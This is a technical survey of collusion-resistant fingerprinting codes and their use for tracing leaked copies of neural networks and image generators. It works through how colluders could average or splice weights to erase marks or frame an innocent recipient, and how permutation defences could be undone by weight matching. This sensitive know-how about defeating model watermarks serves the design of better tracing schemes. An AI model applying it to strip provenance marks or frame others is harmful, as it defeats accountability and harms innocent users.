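In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) wanted a code that still catches a colluder when a constant fraction of all marks is wrong. Existing codes could not do this for large coalitions, because the colluders' copies agree at too few marks. With Tardos's biases and no cutoff, three colluders agree at about 62% of the marks on average, but a hundred agree at only about 11%. If the colluders can change every mark where they agree, they can leak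 a word of all 0s, which carries no information about them.

Bun and colleagues solve this by adding dummy marks. They show that Tardos's code tolerates errors in 1/25 of the marks at which all colluders agree. They take a code with d marks, add 2d marks that are 0 in every copy and 2d that are 1 in every copy, then shuffle all 5d into a secret order. Colluders cannot tell a dummy from a real mark on which they agree, so most of the errors they introduce land on dummies, which the developer discards before computing the scores. The longer code tolerates errors in 1/75 of all its marks, so a code of 10,000 marks grows to 50,000, of which about 660 may be wrong. Bun and colleagues did not try to optimise the 1/75 fraction.

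Missing marks are easier to handle than wrong ones because the developer can see which are missing. If a code tolerates a fraction β of wrong bits, it also tolerates nearly 2β of missing bits, since the developer can fill the blanks at random and get about half of them right. A code that tolerates that many missing bits does not necessarily tolerate a fraction β of wrong ones. Bun and colleagues report that Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery had built codes of nearly optimal length that still work when almost all marks are lost, as long as the remaining ones satisfy the marking assumption.

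*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses that code because Tardos's original code is not robust when an adversary chooses which marks to erase. This weakness affects only the chance of catching colluders.

Unreadable marks can make framing easier in a frameproof code if the developer accepts a recipient who matches a high share of the readable ones. If compression makes the marks that separate the victim from the colluders unreadable, the colluders can match the victim at every mark that is left. In the 15-place code for a million recipients, losing three places can be enough to produce a match of 12 out of 12. The developer should therefore count each unreadable mark as a mismatch and keep the threshold at 13 of the original 15 places.

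*The Blob* (2020) gives a simple estimate of what erasures cost in random codes. Under the marking assumption, a binary code for M recipients needs about

(π²/2) · c² · ln(M/P)

marks, where P is the permitted chance of a false accusation. If colluders can erase a fraction ε of their undetectable marks, the length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)². For a million recipients, coalitions of three and P = 1/1,000, the formula gives about 920 marks. If half the undetectable marks may be erased, it gives about 3,700.

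The factor is a square because the colluders' total score comes, on average, only from undetectable marks. Erasing half of the undetectable marks halves that score, while the detectable marks keep adding random variation. Since the score grows in proportion to the code's length and the variation only with its square root, the developer needs four times as many marks. Doubling the code, as Billet and Phan do when half its marks are lost, is enough when detectable and undetectable marks are lost at the same rate.

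*Making Collusion-Secure Codes (More) Robust against Bit Erasure* (Nuida, 2009) introduced the first general method for converting an ordinary tracing code into one that withstands a limited number of erased undetectable marks. For a coalition of size c, applying the method to Nuida and colleagues' earlier codes gives a length of order c²(log c)², compared with c² for Tardos's code.

### What quantitative frameproof codes count

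The quantitative frameproof codes of Zhong and colleagues also have a parameter called s, which counts colluders rather than lucky flips or separating marks. Their definition requires at least one mark at which fewer than s of the c colluders hold the outsider's symbol. With s = 1, no colluder may hold it there, which is the ordinary narrow-sense condition.

Raising their s weakens the requirement, because it assumes weaker colluders. Suppose three colluders each match the victim's codeword in a different third of the places. Exactly one colluder has the victim's symbol at each place, so the condition for s = 2 holds throughout. Yet under the marking assumption, the three can copy the victim's entire codeword.

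For any value of s as Zhong and colleagues use it, the definition requires only one suitable mark, and damage to that mark can remove the protection. A developer who accepts near matches needs many separating marks, as the condition e + s + 1 requires, where s instead means the number of lucky flips. Limiting the number of positions where codewords agree provides these marks, but increasing Zhong and colleagues' s does not.

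## Whether marks written into weights obey the marking assumption

The marking assumption combines four claims about colluders who pool their copies:

- marks on which their copies agree stay fixed;
- the colluders can find out where their copies differ;
- every mark in the leaked copy carries a symbol that one of them held;
- the colluders can set each detectable mark separately.

With binary marks, protecting innocent recipients depends only on the marks that the colluders' copies share staying unchanged. The assumption also limits which symbols colluders can use where their copies differ, but this matters only for larger alphabets. Colluders who cannot find the differences or set marks separately are weaker than the assumption allows.

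### Marks as directions in weight space

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The developer secretly chooses n carriers u₁, …, uₙ. These are directions in that space, each of length one and at right angles to all the others. To write a codeword, the developer moves the base model W₀ a small distance α forwards or backwards along each carrier. If recipient j's bits are bⱼ₁, …, bⱼₙ, each +1 or −1, then that recipient's copy is

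Wⱼ = W₀ + α(bⱼ₁u₁ + bⱼ₂u₂ + … + bⱼₙuₙ).

To read mark i from a leaked model, the developer subtracts W₀ from the model's weights, multiplies each entry of the difference by the matching entry of uᵢ and adds up the products. The total is the projection on uᵢ, and its sign is the bit.

Trappe, Wu and Liu, in *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, use the same arrangement for images and other media, with the original picture or recording as W₀. The results below on mixing and framing are derived here from this linear model, not taken from a published experiment.

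Suppose c colluders multiply their copies by coefficients λ₁, …, λ_c that add up to one, and then add the copies together. The base model comes through unchanged, and the projection on uᵢ becomes

α(λ₁b₁ᵢ + λ₂b₂ᵢ + … + λ_c b_cᵢ).

If all the colluders hold the same bit b, this equals αb because the coefficients add up to one. A mark they agree on therefore keeps its sign and full strength, even if some coefficients are negative, as in 2A − B. Coefficients with a different total would rescale the mark and also every weight of the base model, which generally changes what the model computes.

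In practice the strength is approximate, because files store weights with limited precision. Kuribayashi and Kato (2010) examined this effect in marked media in *Impact of Rounding Error on Spread Spectrum Fingerprinting Scheme*. Earlier analyses had assumed that averaging c copies reduces each recipient's private signal to 1/c of its strength, but Kuribayashi and Kato found that the loss depends strongly on rounding. For example, if two copies store neighbouring values for a weight, the average lies between them and rounding returns one of the two. The effect is greatest for marks that are small compared with the rounding step.

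Colluders who compare their copies learn less from weights than from documents. If each carrier is spread over all the weights, almost every weight contains a trace of every mark. Two colluders who subtract one copy from the other get a single vector, the signed sum of the carriers at which they differ, multiplied by 2α. Its length is 2α√d for d differing marks, so colluders who know α can work out how many marks differ. They cannot tell which carriers make up the vector, because countless sets of directions have the same sum. If the copies differ at only one mark, however, their difference reveals that carrier completely.

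### Four marks and an innocent recipient

Suppose recipient A holds ++−−, recipient B holds +−+− and an innocent recipient J holds +++−. A and B differ only at marks 2 and 3, and J matches both of them at marks 1 and 4. Under the marking assumption, A and B can therefore produce J's codeword.

The table shows what happens if they mix their whole models instead, with the projections in units of α.

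| Share of A's copy | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Extracted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | ++−− |
| 70% | +1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | ++−− |
| 50% | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +??− |
| 30% | +1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −1 | +−+− |

If A's share of the mixture is λ, the projection is 2λ − 1 at mark 2 and 1 − 2λ at mark 3. These have opposite signs unless both are zero, whereas J's codeword has a plus at both marks. The mixture has A's codeword when λ is above 50% and B's when it is below. The pair can therefore choose which of them the developer will accuse, but they cannot choose J.

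At exactly 50%, both projections are zero, and rounding errors or other small disturbances decide the signs. If the signs are as random as two fair coin flips, the developer reads J's codeword a quarter of the time. The colluders cannot check the outcome and try again, because they need the secret carriers to read the marks. The developer can see that both projections are close to zero and treat those marks as unreadable. A developer who counts unreadable marks as mismatches will not accuse J.

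The zeros also show where the colluders' copies differed, but this may not identify the colluders. The average of A's and B's copies has exactly the same weights as the average of J's copy and a copy marked +−−−, so nobody could determine from the marks which pair made it. The developer must choose codewords that prevent this ambiguity, such as those of a secure frameproof code.

### Averages of three copies

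With three colluders, plain averaging is more dangerous. If none of the three coefficients exceeds one half, each mark takes the sign shared by at least two copies, which produces the majority word. Suppose the holder of ++++ joins A and B. The average of the three copies has projections of +1, +1/3, +1/3 and −1/3, which the developer reads as +++−, J's word. The three have framed J without knowing anything about the marks, and perhaps without meaning to.

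Whole-model mixing still gives three colluders much less freedom than the marking assumption allows. Where one colluder's bit differs from the other two, the mixture follows that colluder only if their coefficient is above one half. The coefficients sum to one, so at most two can be above one half. Leaving aside exact ties, the three can therefore produce at most seven words, however many marks they detect. These are their own three codewords, the majority word and three others that need a negative coefficient. With 20 detectable marks, the marking assumption would allow 1,048,576 words.

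The strength of the projections can also expose the forgery. In J's own copy, all four projections have full strength. If the signs of marks 2, 3 and 4 in the forged copy match J's codeword, their strengths add up to the full strength of one mark, whatever coefficients the colluders use. At least one of the three is therefore at a third of full strength or less.

Trappe and colleagues designed a detector around this gap. It reads a mark as 1 only if the projection is close to full strength, which should happen only where all the colluders hold a 1. The developer then suspects everyone who has a 1 at all of those marks. The researchers simulated three colluders among 20 recipients, using the earlier 16-mark affine-plane code with every bit flipped, 16 carriers and a host signal of 10,000 random numbers. They tried thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90% of the expected strength. At 90%, the detector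 put the most colluders under suspicion, but also the most innocent recipients, because it read fewer marks as 1 and so ruled out fewer people.

A developer can avoid majority words by giving each recipient a private direction. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) does this in one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A secret random matrix turns the layer's 73,728 weights into a vector of 1,000 numbers, and training pushes this vector towards the recipient's direction. The developer scores a recipient by dividing the vector's projection on their direction by the vector's length.

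When c colluders average their copies, each contributes 1/c of a full projection. The average of c perpendicular directions has length 1/√c, so each colluder's expected score is

(1/c) / (1/√c) = 1/√c,

and an innocent recipient's is 0. For six colluders this is about 0.41. In a test with 500 random coalitions, all the colluders scored above the accusation threshold of 0.11, even after six of them had averaged their copies and switched off 80% of the neurons.

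In the linear model, this scheme works like the identity code. Mixtures of whole models have no component along an innocent recipient's direction, however many recipients collude. The scheme also shares the identity code's drawback, since every recipient needs a separate direction.

### Marks in separate layers

A and B can frame J without a third colluder if the developer stores each mark's carrier entirely within one layer and puts marks 2 and 3 in different layers. The pair takes the layer with mark 2 from A's copy and the layer with mark 3 from B's. Both marks are then positive in the combined model, and marks 1 and 4 are the same in both copies.

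The resulting model has exactly the same weights as J's copy, so it works equally well. All its projections have full strength, so the developer cannot detect the forgery by looking for weak marks.

The colluders can find the two layers by comparing their copies. Even if they don't know which layer holds which mark, they can take one layer from each copy and have an even chance of writing J's codeword. The other choice gives +−−−. More generally, if the marks at which two copies differ fall into g groups stored in separate layers, the pair can write 2^g words by choosing one copy for each group. With one mark per group, they can write every word the marking assumption allows.

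Colluders cannot choose each mark's bit separately when the marks' secret carriers share the same weights. Suppose A and B combine their copies of a layer of 73,728 weights, taking a random 60% of the weights from A's copy and the rest from B's. If each carrier is spread evenly over the layer, about 60% of every carrier comes from A's copy, so all the detectable marks end up with A's bits, at a fifth of full strength.

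This method disturbs agreed marks slightly, because the carriers are no longer at right angles once they are cut up. With an even split, random carriers and 24 differing marks, the typical disturbance to an agreed mark is √(24/73,728), or about 1.8% of its full strength, which is far too little to change its sign.

Two colluders therefore have less freedom than the marking assumption allows when the carriers are secret and spread over the same weights. They have all the freedom it describes when the marks are in separate layers. To get the tighter restriction, a developer can spread every secret carrier over the whole model or put them all in a single layer.

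Some schemes put all their marks in one place and don't give each mark its own carrier. *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adds a normalisation layer to an image generator. Two small networks calculate the layer's scale and shift values from a 128-bit codeword. In one version, the layer has one scale value and one shift value for each of 64 or 128 channels. In another, it has a separate pair for every position in every channel, which gives more than 130,000 pairs when there are 128 channels. The later scheme for text-to-image models stores 48 bits in 128 scale values and 128 shift values.

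Without further protection, two recipients who compare such copies find the marked layer immediately. They can then take the scale values from one copy and the shifts from the other, or choose which copy to use for each channel. But each of these numbers can depend on the whole codeword, so swapping one does not simply set one bit. A decoder network, trained together with the model, reads the bits from the generated images, and the linear derivation does not predict what the decoder will read from a mixture. Fei and colleagues found that the average of two colluders' models matches each one's codeword at about 75% of the bits, as expected if the bits on which the colluders agree survive and the rest are random. This figure is an average over all the bits, so it cannot confirm that every agreed bit survived.

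*Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) studies the same difficulty in sound recordings that carry a different hidden message for each listener. Across five systems with learned decoders, averaging two copies made tracing fail in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, with little loss of sound quality. According to the paper, classical analysis of codes cannot predict which message a learned decoder will read from the average, or whether that message still identifies one of the colluders.

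### Why averaged models still work

Averaging is a useful attack only if the merged model still works. Marked copies usually come from the same base model and differ from it only slightly. For such small differences, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights, so the averaged model's output is close to the average of the copies' outputs. The average of two arbitrary networks need not behave like either of them, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

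Research on this subject began with less closely related models. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that paths of low error connect independently trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging weights can improve a model's performance on new data. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model, and found that these "model soups" could be more accurate without taking longer to run.

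Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding from this history that a straight-line mixture of two independently trained models often performs well. The low-error paths between such models are generally curved. Two networks are linearly mode-connected if error stays low along the straight line between them. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point often have this property, but independently trained ones usually do not. One reason is that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the function it computes. Two networks may therefore have similar units in different positions, and averaging the networks combines units that do different jobs.

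Fei and colleagues use this effect as a defence in their text-to-image scheme. For each recipient, they reorder the channels of the added module, rescale them and flip some of their signs, with compensating changes elsewhere in the module that keep its output the same. The channels of different copies therefore no longer line up.

Averaging two copies gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of about 24 without the defence and 80 with it. This distance compares generated images with real ones, and a lower value means better images. Even a mixture with 10% of one copy produced badly damaged images. Each of the three changes alone pushed the distance above 60.

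Fei and colleagues also tried three other ways of merging two protected copies. One picked each weight at random from either copy, another kept the weight with the larger absolute value, and the third used the formula

√((θ₁² + θ₂²)/2)

for each pair of weights θ₁ and θ₂. All three ruined the images. But these tests used only copies with the defence, so they don't show whether such merges would preserve the function of ordinary marked copies. As written, the third formula also makes every negative weight positive, which would damage most models even without the defence.

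Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging two marked copies of an image classifier kept its accuracy high. However, in some designs, including networks with batch normalisation layers (which rescale signals using statistics of the data), training different marks into the copies made them diverge, so updates learned on one copy no longer suited the others. The researchers countered this by training the copies to respond similarly to a set of additional examples.

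### Changes to marks that colluders share

The linear result protects marks that are the same in all the colluders' copies, but only if the colluders just mix those copies. Fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights or neurons) and random noise can change any mark. A recipient who acts alone has no detectable marks, so any bit these changes flip violates the marking assumption.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model for 10,000 steps and still read more than 90% of its 48 bits correctly, so fewer than five were wrong on average. They had trained the marks to withstand the small change in weights that would harm them most. Without this training, accuracy was about seven percentage points lower, which means roughly seven or eight wrong bits, while the rule that accepts 41 matches out of 48 allows only seven.

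These error rates are far above the one mark in about 730 that the longest code in Nuida and colleagues' table tolerates. But random flips do not favour any particular innocent recipient, so the developer is more likely to accuse nobody.

How easily a mark flips depends on how large the change to the weights is and where it falls. A change of length T that is unrelated to the carriers and spread evenly over N weights typically moves each projection by T/√N. In a layer of 73,728 weights, T must reach about 272α before this typical movement equals the mark strength α. A change of that length is 39 times as long as the whole pattern of 48 marks, and it flips about 16% of the bits.

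Someone who knows which 256 numbers hold the marks can alter those numbers alone and do the same damage with a change of only 16α. Marks that colluders can locate are therefore easier to destroy as well as to rearrange. Fine-tuning may also damage the marks more than this estimate suggests, because the changes it makes to the weights are not random. If the marks slightly impair the model, further training will tend to undo them.

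Pruning weakens marks more predictably. If it removes 80% of the weights without regard to the carriers, a spread-out mark keeps about a fifth of its strength. When the developer subtracts W₀, the missing base-model weights also add noise, which can flip marks that are already weak.

A scheme that cannot prevent changes to agreed marks can still make those changes damage the model. Fei and colleagues removed the added module from their model and, in another test, reset its weights to random values. The share of correct bits fell to 51% and 50%, about what guessing would give, so a recipient acting alone could erase all the marks. But both changes also ruined the images. Their similarity to the unmarked model's images, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 31.8 decibels to 8.5 and 12.2. Fei and colleagues expect that repairing such a model by fine-tuning would take considerable effort.

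Anyone who obtains the unmarked base model, W₀, can rewrite the marks without this drawback. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González note that in ordinary training, owners trust that nobody else has had access to the unmarked weights. A single recipient with W₀ could remove every mark by leaking it instead of their marked copy, W. In the linear model, they could also compute 2W₀ − W, which reverses the sign of every mark. For example, recipient A could turn ++−− into −−++, at full strength, and frame whoever holds that codeword. The coefficients 2 and −1 still add up to one, but W₀ acts as an additional copy that matches nobody's marks.

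Anyone who learns the carriers can set any mark they like by moving the model's weights along that mark's carrier. The codebook of a frameproof code can be public, but the developer must still keep the carriers and the unmarked weights secret.

### Copies that recipients have fine-tuned separately

Recipients often train a model further on their own data before they pool their copies. The copies then differ at nearly every weight, even if the developer put all the marks in one layer, so comparing them no longer shows where the marks are. The colluders can still combine whole layers from different copies without knowing where the marks are, although layers adapted to different tasks may not work well together.

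In the linear model, each copy now contains an additional change tⱼ from training. An agreed mark with bit b has the projection

αb + λ₁(t₁ · uᵢ) + λ₂(t₂ · uᵢ) + … + λ_c(t_c · uᵢ),

where the dot stands for a projection. If the training changes are independent and of similar size, their combined effect is proportional to

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_c²).

Averaging can make agreed marks easier to read. Averaging four copies with equal coefficients halves the effect of training relative to a single copy but leaves the agreed marks at full strength.

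Large coefficients of opposite sign instead amplify the effect of training. The effect is about 2.2 times as large in the mixture 2A − B as in one copy, and about 15 times as large in 11A − 10B, which could flip many agreed marks. But these mixtures also exaggerate the differences in what the two models learned, so they may not be worth leaking.

If the recipients trained on similar data, their changes share a common part. Averaging does not reduce that part, and if it is large enough to flip an agreed mark in one copy, it may flip that mark in all of them.

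In federated learning, training can also carry one participant's marks into another's copy. Each participant trains a marked copy and sends an update to a central server, which combines the updates and applies them to everyone's model. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warn that these updates probably contain traces of the marks in the participants' copies. A participant could then leak a copy containing traces of an innocent participant's marks without colluding with anyone. Their weight marks avoid this problem because all participants' directions are at right angles to one another within the same secret projection. Each time the server strengthens one participant's mark, it also cancels the traces of the others. The marks they embedded as answers to trigger inputs lacked this protection, and traces from other participants' copies made them much less reliable.

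## Averaged image generators: what happens to the marks

In the linear model, averaging two copies preserves the marks they share and leaves the others close to zero, where small disturbances determine the bit. Tests on real image generators mostly match this.

Fei and colleagues published the broadest comparison in June 2026. They used Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model in which one network turns random noise into a compressed picture and a second, the image decoder, expands it to full size. Each copy had a random 48-bit codeword, which another network, the extractor, read from the generated pictures.

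They tested five schemes. Four mark the image decoder: their own new scheme; the normalisation layer that Fei and colleagues designed for an older type of generator; WOUAF, which adjusts the decoder's weights to match the codeword; and the scheme in *The Stable Signature* (2023), which fine-tunes the decoder separately for each recipient. The fifth, from *AquaLoRA* (2024), marks the network that removes the noise.

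### Averaging two copies

For each scheme, Fei and colleagues averaged the copies carrying each of 20 random pairs of codewords. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as pictures get worse, and the share of bits that matched each colluder's codeword. The last column shows how often a test linked a picture to a colluder named in advance, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

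| Scheme | FID, single copy | FID, averaged copy | Match with each colluder | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | 23.97 | 24.19 | 76.4%, 76.3% | 53% |
| *The Stable Signature* | 24.06 | 23.82 | 75.4%, 75.0% | 41% |
| WOUAF | 23.93 | 23.65 | 76.8%, 75.2% | 47% |
| *AquaLoRA* | 24.92 | 27.79 | 70.6%, 71.4% | 45% |
| New scheme, without its defence | 24.03 | 23.55 | 74.6%, 74.7% | 47% |

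Averaging made the pictures noticeably worse only for *AquaLoRA*.

The match rates also show roughly how well the shared marks survived. Where two copies differ, any bit the extractor reads matches exactly one of them, so the match rate on these marks, averaged over both colluders, is always 50%. Two random codewords agree at about half their marks, so an overall average of 75% means the extractor read nearly all the shared marks correctly. For *AquaLoRA*, the average of 71% implies that the extractor read about 92% of them correctly, compared with 95% of all marks in a single copy. These estimates could be off by about two percentage points, because the 20 pairs may not have agreed at exactly half their marks.

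### The risk to innocent recipients

Fei and colleagues don't report how often a merged copy matched a recipient who took no part in the merging. Before the merging tests, they compared extracted words with wrong codewords about a million times and found no false match at their threshold of 41 bits out of 48.

If two colluders average blindly and the codewords are random, an innocent recipient has about a 3 in 10 million chance of reaching that threshold, and each colluder has about a 6% chance. Among 10,000 innocent recipients, the expected number who reach it is about 0.003.

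Lowering the threshold catches more colluders but also flags more innocent recipients. With random bits, a threshold of 37 matches has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,000, close to the rate in the table. A colluder reaches it about 44% of the time, close to the measured detection rates. That threshold may be reasonable for testing one named suspect, but a developer who searched 10,000 recipients would on average find 1.1 innocent recipients and 0.9 colluders at or above it.

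Fei and colleagues suggest that a suitable code could work better than random codewords, for instance one in which any two codewords differ at 12 or more marks. Such a code would help the developer correct errors in a single copy, but it would not prevent framing. Suppose an innocent recipient's codeword is all 0s, one colluder's has 1s only at the first 12 marks, and another's has 1s only at the next 12. Any two of these differ at 12 or more marks. The colluders' copies differ at all 24 of those marks, so under the marking assumption the colluders can set them all to 0 and produce the innocent recipient's codeword.

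Even blind averaging is risky with these codewords. If each of the 24 marks comes out at random, the innocent recipient reaches 41 matches about 3% of the time, roughly 100,000 times as often as an unrelated random codeword would.

### Three to twenty colluders

Fei and colleagues also averaged 3, 5, 10 and 20 copies in every scheme except *AquaLoRA*. Averaging with equal weights should give each mark the bit that most colluders hold. If c colluders have random codewords and a coin flip settles ties, the chance that the majority bit matches a given colluder's bit is

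1/2 + C(2m, m) / 2^(2m + 1),

where m is c/2 rounded down and C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m. The second column of the next table gives this chance, which is a fresh calculation and does not come from the paper. The other columns give the measured match, averaged over the colluders. The copies in the last column include the new scheme's defence.

| Colluders | Majority vote | Normalisation layer | *The Stable Signature* | WOUAF | New scheme |
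|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 76.3% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 58.9% |

The measured rates are close to what a majority vote predicts, although the sample appears to be small. For three or more colluders, every published average matches a value that a single coalition and a single 48-bit word could produce. The 75.69% for three colluders, for example, is 109 matches out of 144. If each entry comes from one coalition, chance alone could easily move it by two points. With twenty colluders, three of the four rates are 1.2 to 2.8 points below the prediction, possibly because a narrow majority, such as eleven to nine, leaves a weak signal that the extractor can misread.

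On average, then, merging does no more than the marking assumption allows. But a few shared marks could flip every time without changing these averages much. For large coalitions, the match rates provide almost no evidence about shared marks, because the members share hardly any. Three random codewords agree at 12 of 48 marks on average, five agree at 3, and ten usually agree at none. The marking assumption would let twenty colluders produce almost any word, so the results for coalitions of that size show only that plain averaging follows the majority.

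Accusing the holder of the closest codeword is risky when the coalition is large. With twenty colluders, each matches the merged word at about 28 marks, while the closest of 10,000 innocent recipients typically matches at about 37. Without a threshold, the developer would nearly always accuse an innocent person.

### Tests of individual marks

Two of the earlier papers examined individual marks. *The Stable Signature* prepared image decoders with ten different codewords, averaged ten random pairs of them and generated 100 pictures from each average. The extractor returned the shared bit where both decoders in a pair had the same one, and a random bit where they differed. The experiment produced 48,000 readings, but from only 480 marks, 48 for each pair, and the two decoders would have agreed at about half of them.

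The researchers also recorded the extractor's raw output, the number it produces before rounding to 0 or 1. Where both copies had a 1, this output had about the same distribution as in a single copy. Averaging had therefore not weakened the shared marks, which is what the linear model predicts.

*AquaLoRA* reports the average bit that the extractor read from two copies merged in equal parts.

| | Second copy has 0 | Second copy has 1 |
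|---|---|---|
| First copy has 0 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| First copy has 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Both papers conclude that their marks satisfy the marking assumption, although neither scheme was designed to. The colluders in these tests could not choose the bits at marks where their copies differed, although the assumption allows it. However, the extractor in *AquaLoRA* misread 3% to 4% of the shared bits. With about 24 shared marks, that is roughly one error per word, which could be enough to frame someone if a code provides only one separating mark. Merging may not have caused these errors, because the extractor makes about as many when it reads a single copy.

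A developer with many pictures from a leaked model could probably do better. *The Stable Signature* models the raw output at a differing mark as the average of the two copies' outputs, which centres on zero. The developer could average the raw outputs over many pictures to reduce random errors at the shared marks, and treat any mark whose average is near zero as unreadable. Neither paper tested this. Both tested only equal averages of whole copies, not colluders who take different layers from different copies to imitate a particular recipient.

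### A defence that ruins averaged copies

Fei and colleagues make merged copies useless instead of trying to trace them more reliably. In *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios*, Lei, Gai and colleagues (2025) had already used bad pictures as a deterrent, though not specifically against merging. They hid the mark in the random noise the generator starts from, and trained the image decoder to produce noise if a recipient used unmarked starting noise.

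In Fei and colleagues' scheme, the marked module has 128 channels, which are parallel streams of numbers. Each channel multiplies its input by a set of first weights w, applies a scale γ and a shift β, and multiplies the result by a set of second weights v. For a single input number x and one weight of each kind, a channel contributes

v(γwx + β)

to the module's output, which is the sum over all channels. For each recipient, the developer transforms the module in three steps.

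1. **Reordering.** The developer shuffles the channels, moving each channel's weights, scale and shift together. The order of the terms does not affect their sum.

2. **Rescaling.** In each channel, the developer multiplies w by a random number a, γ by another number b and β by ab, then divides v by ab. The factors cancel, so the channel's contribution stays the same.

3. **Sign flips.** The developer repeats the second step with a and b each set to 1 or −1 at random.

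These changes can ruin an average. Suppose a channel has γ = 1 and β = 0, and one copy has w = 2 and v = 3, so the channel contributes 6x. After a sign flip, another copy has w = −2 and v = −3, which also gives 6x. Both weights average to zero, so the merged channel contributes nothing. Reordering can also change the output. If one copy has channels with (w, v) = (2, 3) and (1, 5), and another has them in the opposite order, each copy gives 11x, but averaging their weights gives 12x.

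Models made by averaging two protected copies produced pictures with an FID of 79.51, and adding more colluders did not improve the pictures. Their similarity to the unmarked model's pictures, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, was 12.6 decibels with three colluders and 11.0 with twenty, compared with about 30 for the other three schemes.

The bit strings decoded from these ruined images still matched each of two colluders' marks at about 75% of the bits. Fei and colleagues call the weaker match mathematically inevitable. This does not explain why the shared marks survived, because the linear argument applies only when the copies' weights are aligned.

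The defence benefits innocent recipients indirectly, by discouraging colluders from leaking a merged model. It does not change which codewords a coalition could imitate. Colluders can still leak one member's copy unchanged, but the developer then identifies that member.

### Whether colluders can realign their copies

The defence works only if colluders cannot line up the channels again before merging. Fei and colleagues counted the possible alignments but did not test any method of realigning the channels. For C channels there are C! orders and at least 2^(2C) patterns of signs, which gives more than 10^292 combinations when C is 128. They conclude that colluders cannot find the right one.

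This shows only that colluders can't try every combination. There are also 128! ways to assign 128 workers to 128 jobs, but standard algorithms quickly find the best assignment from a table of 16,384 costs. Colluders who can compare the weights directly don't have to guess an alignment and generate a picture to check it.

Researchers who merge models for ordinary purposes have studied this problem for several years. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025) describes weight matching as a search for the order of units that brings two models' weights closest together. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this requires only the weights, and the aligned models often merge into one that performs comparably. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) explains that Git Re-Basin, an established method, solves assignment problems one layer at a time.

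A single failed attempt to align two models would not show that the defence is secure, because a different algorithm might succeed. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives a small example of two nearly identical networks that weight matching aligns correctly but a simple greedy method does not.

These methods were developed mainly to undo reordering. Fei and colleagues' defence also changes scales and signs, so the results don't prove that colluders could break it. But copies of one model should be easier to align than independently trained networks, because every channel in one copy has a counterpart in the other. If colluders realigned their copies, the average should again produce good pictures, and innocent recipients would depend on the codebook and threshold for protection.

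The random seeds for the transformations may be another weakness. Fei and colleagues use each recipient's ID as the seed, but their security analysis assumes that colluders don't know the seeds. If the IDs are ordinary customer numbers, recipients may know their own. The developer can avoid this by deriving each seed from the ID and a long secret key.

Colluders can also average the pictures their copies produce instead of the weights, for example if they run an online image service together. The defence cannot prevent this, because each copy still produces its normal pictures. *The Stable Signature* reports the same pattern when colluders work with pictures: shared bits survive, and differing bits come out at random.

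## Marks read from a model's answers to trigger inputs

Colluders can combine their copies' answers instead of their weights. This matters most for trigger marks, where each secret input, or trigger, is a position in the codeword and the copy's trained answer is the symbol at that position. The developer can read such a codeword by sending the triggers to a suspect online service, without seeing its weights.

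A coalition that wants to offer such a service can merge its copies into one model, whose answers to the triggers are hard to predict. Or it can keep the copies separate, send every question to all of them and choose which answer to return.

Colluders who run their copies side by side have nearly all the freedom that the marking assumption allows. They don't know the triggers in advance, but when their copies disagree on one, they can return any member's answer, invent another or refuse to reply. When the copies agree, the trigger looks like any other question, and changing the answer would only make the service worse. The marking assumption thus becomes a claim about behaviour, that the coalition returns the shared answer whenever all its copies agree. The claim fails if colluders can recognise triggers, for example because the triggers are images of random noise.

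Running c copies takes c times as much compute as running one, and it doesn't help colluders who want to publish the weights. However, defences that ruin merged weights have no effect on it.

### Training copies to withstand merging

*BlackCATT*, published in February 2026, deals with merged image classifiers. In its standard set-up, twenty participants train a classifier by federated learning, ten per round. A trusted server keeps a separate marked copy for each participant. All copies share 250 triggers, which start as random noise.

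The server chooses the labels with a version of Tardos's code in which each trigger has a secret probability for every class instead of a single bias. It then scores each participant by the symmetric rule, where p is now the probability of the label the suspect model gives. With p = 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point.

The server accuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of triggers it has tried. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues allow a one-in-a-million chance of falsely accusing any given participant. By their formula, the threshold after 250 triggers is about 141 points for a classifier with ten classes and 313 for one with a hundred.

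Training each copy to give its own labels to trigger inputs does not alone protect against merging. One experiment used twenty copies of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each copy had its own triggers and labels. Averaging two copies damaged the trigger answers more than any other attack tested.

To measure such damage when all copies share the same triggers, they use the marking-assumption violation rate:

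(number of triggers for which the merged model gives a label that no colluder holds) / (total number of triggers).

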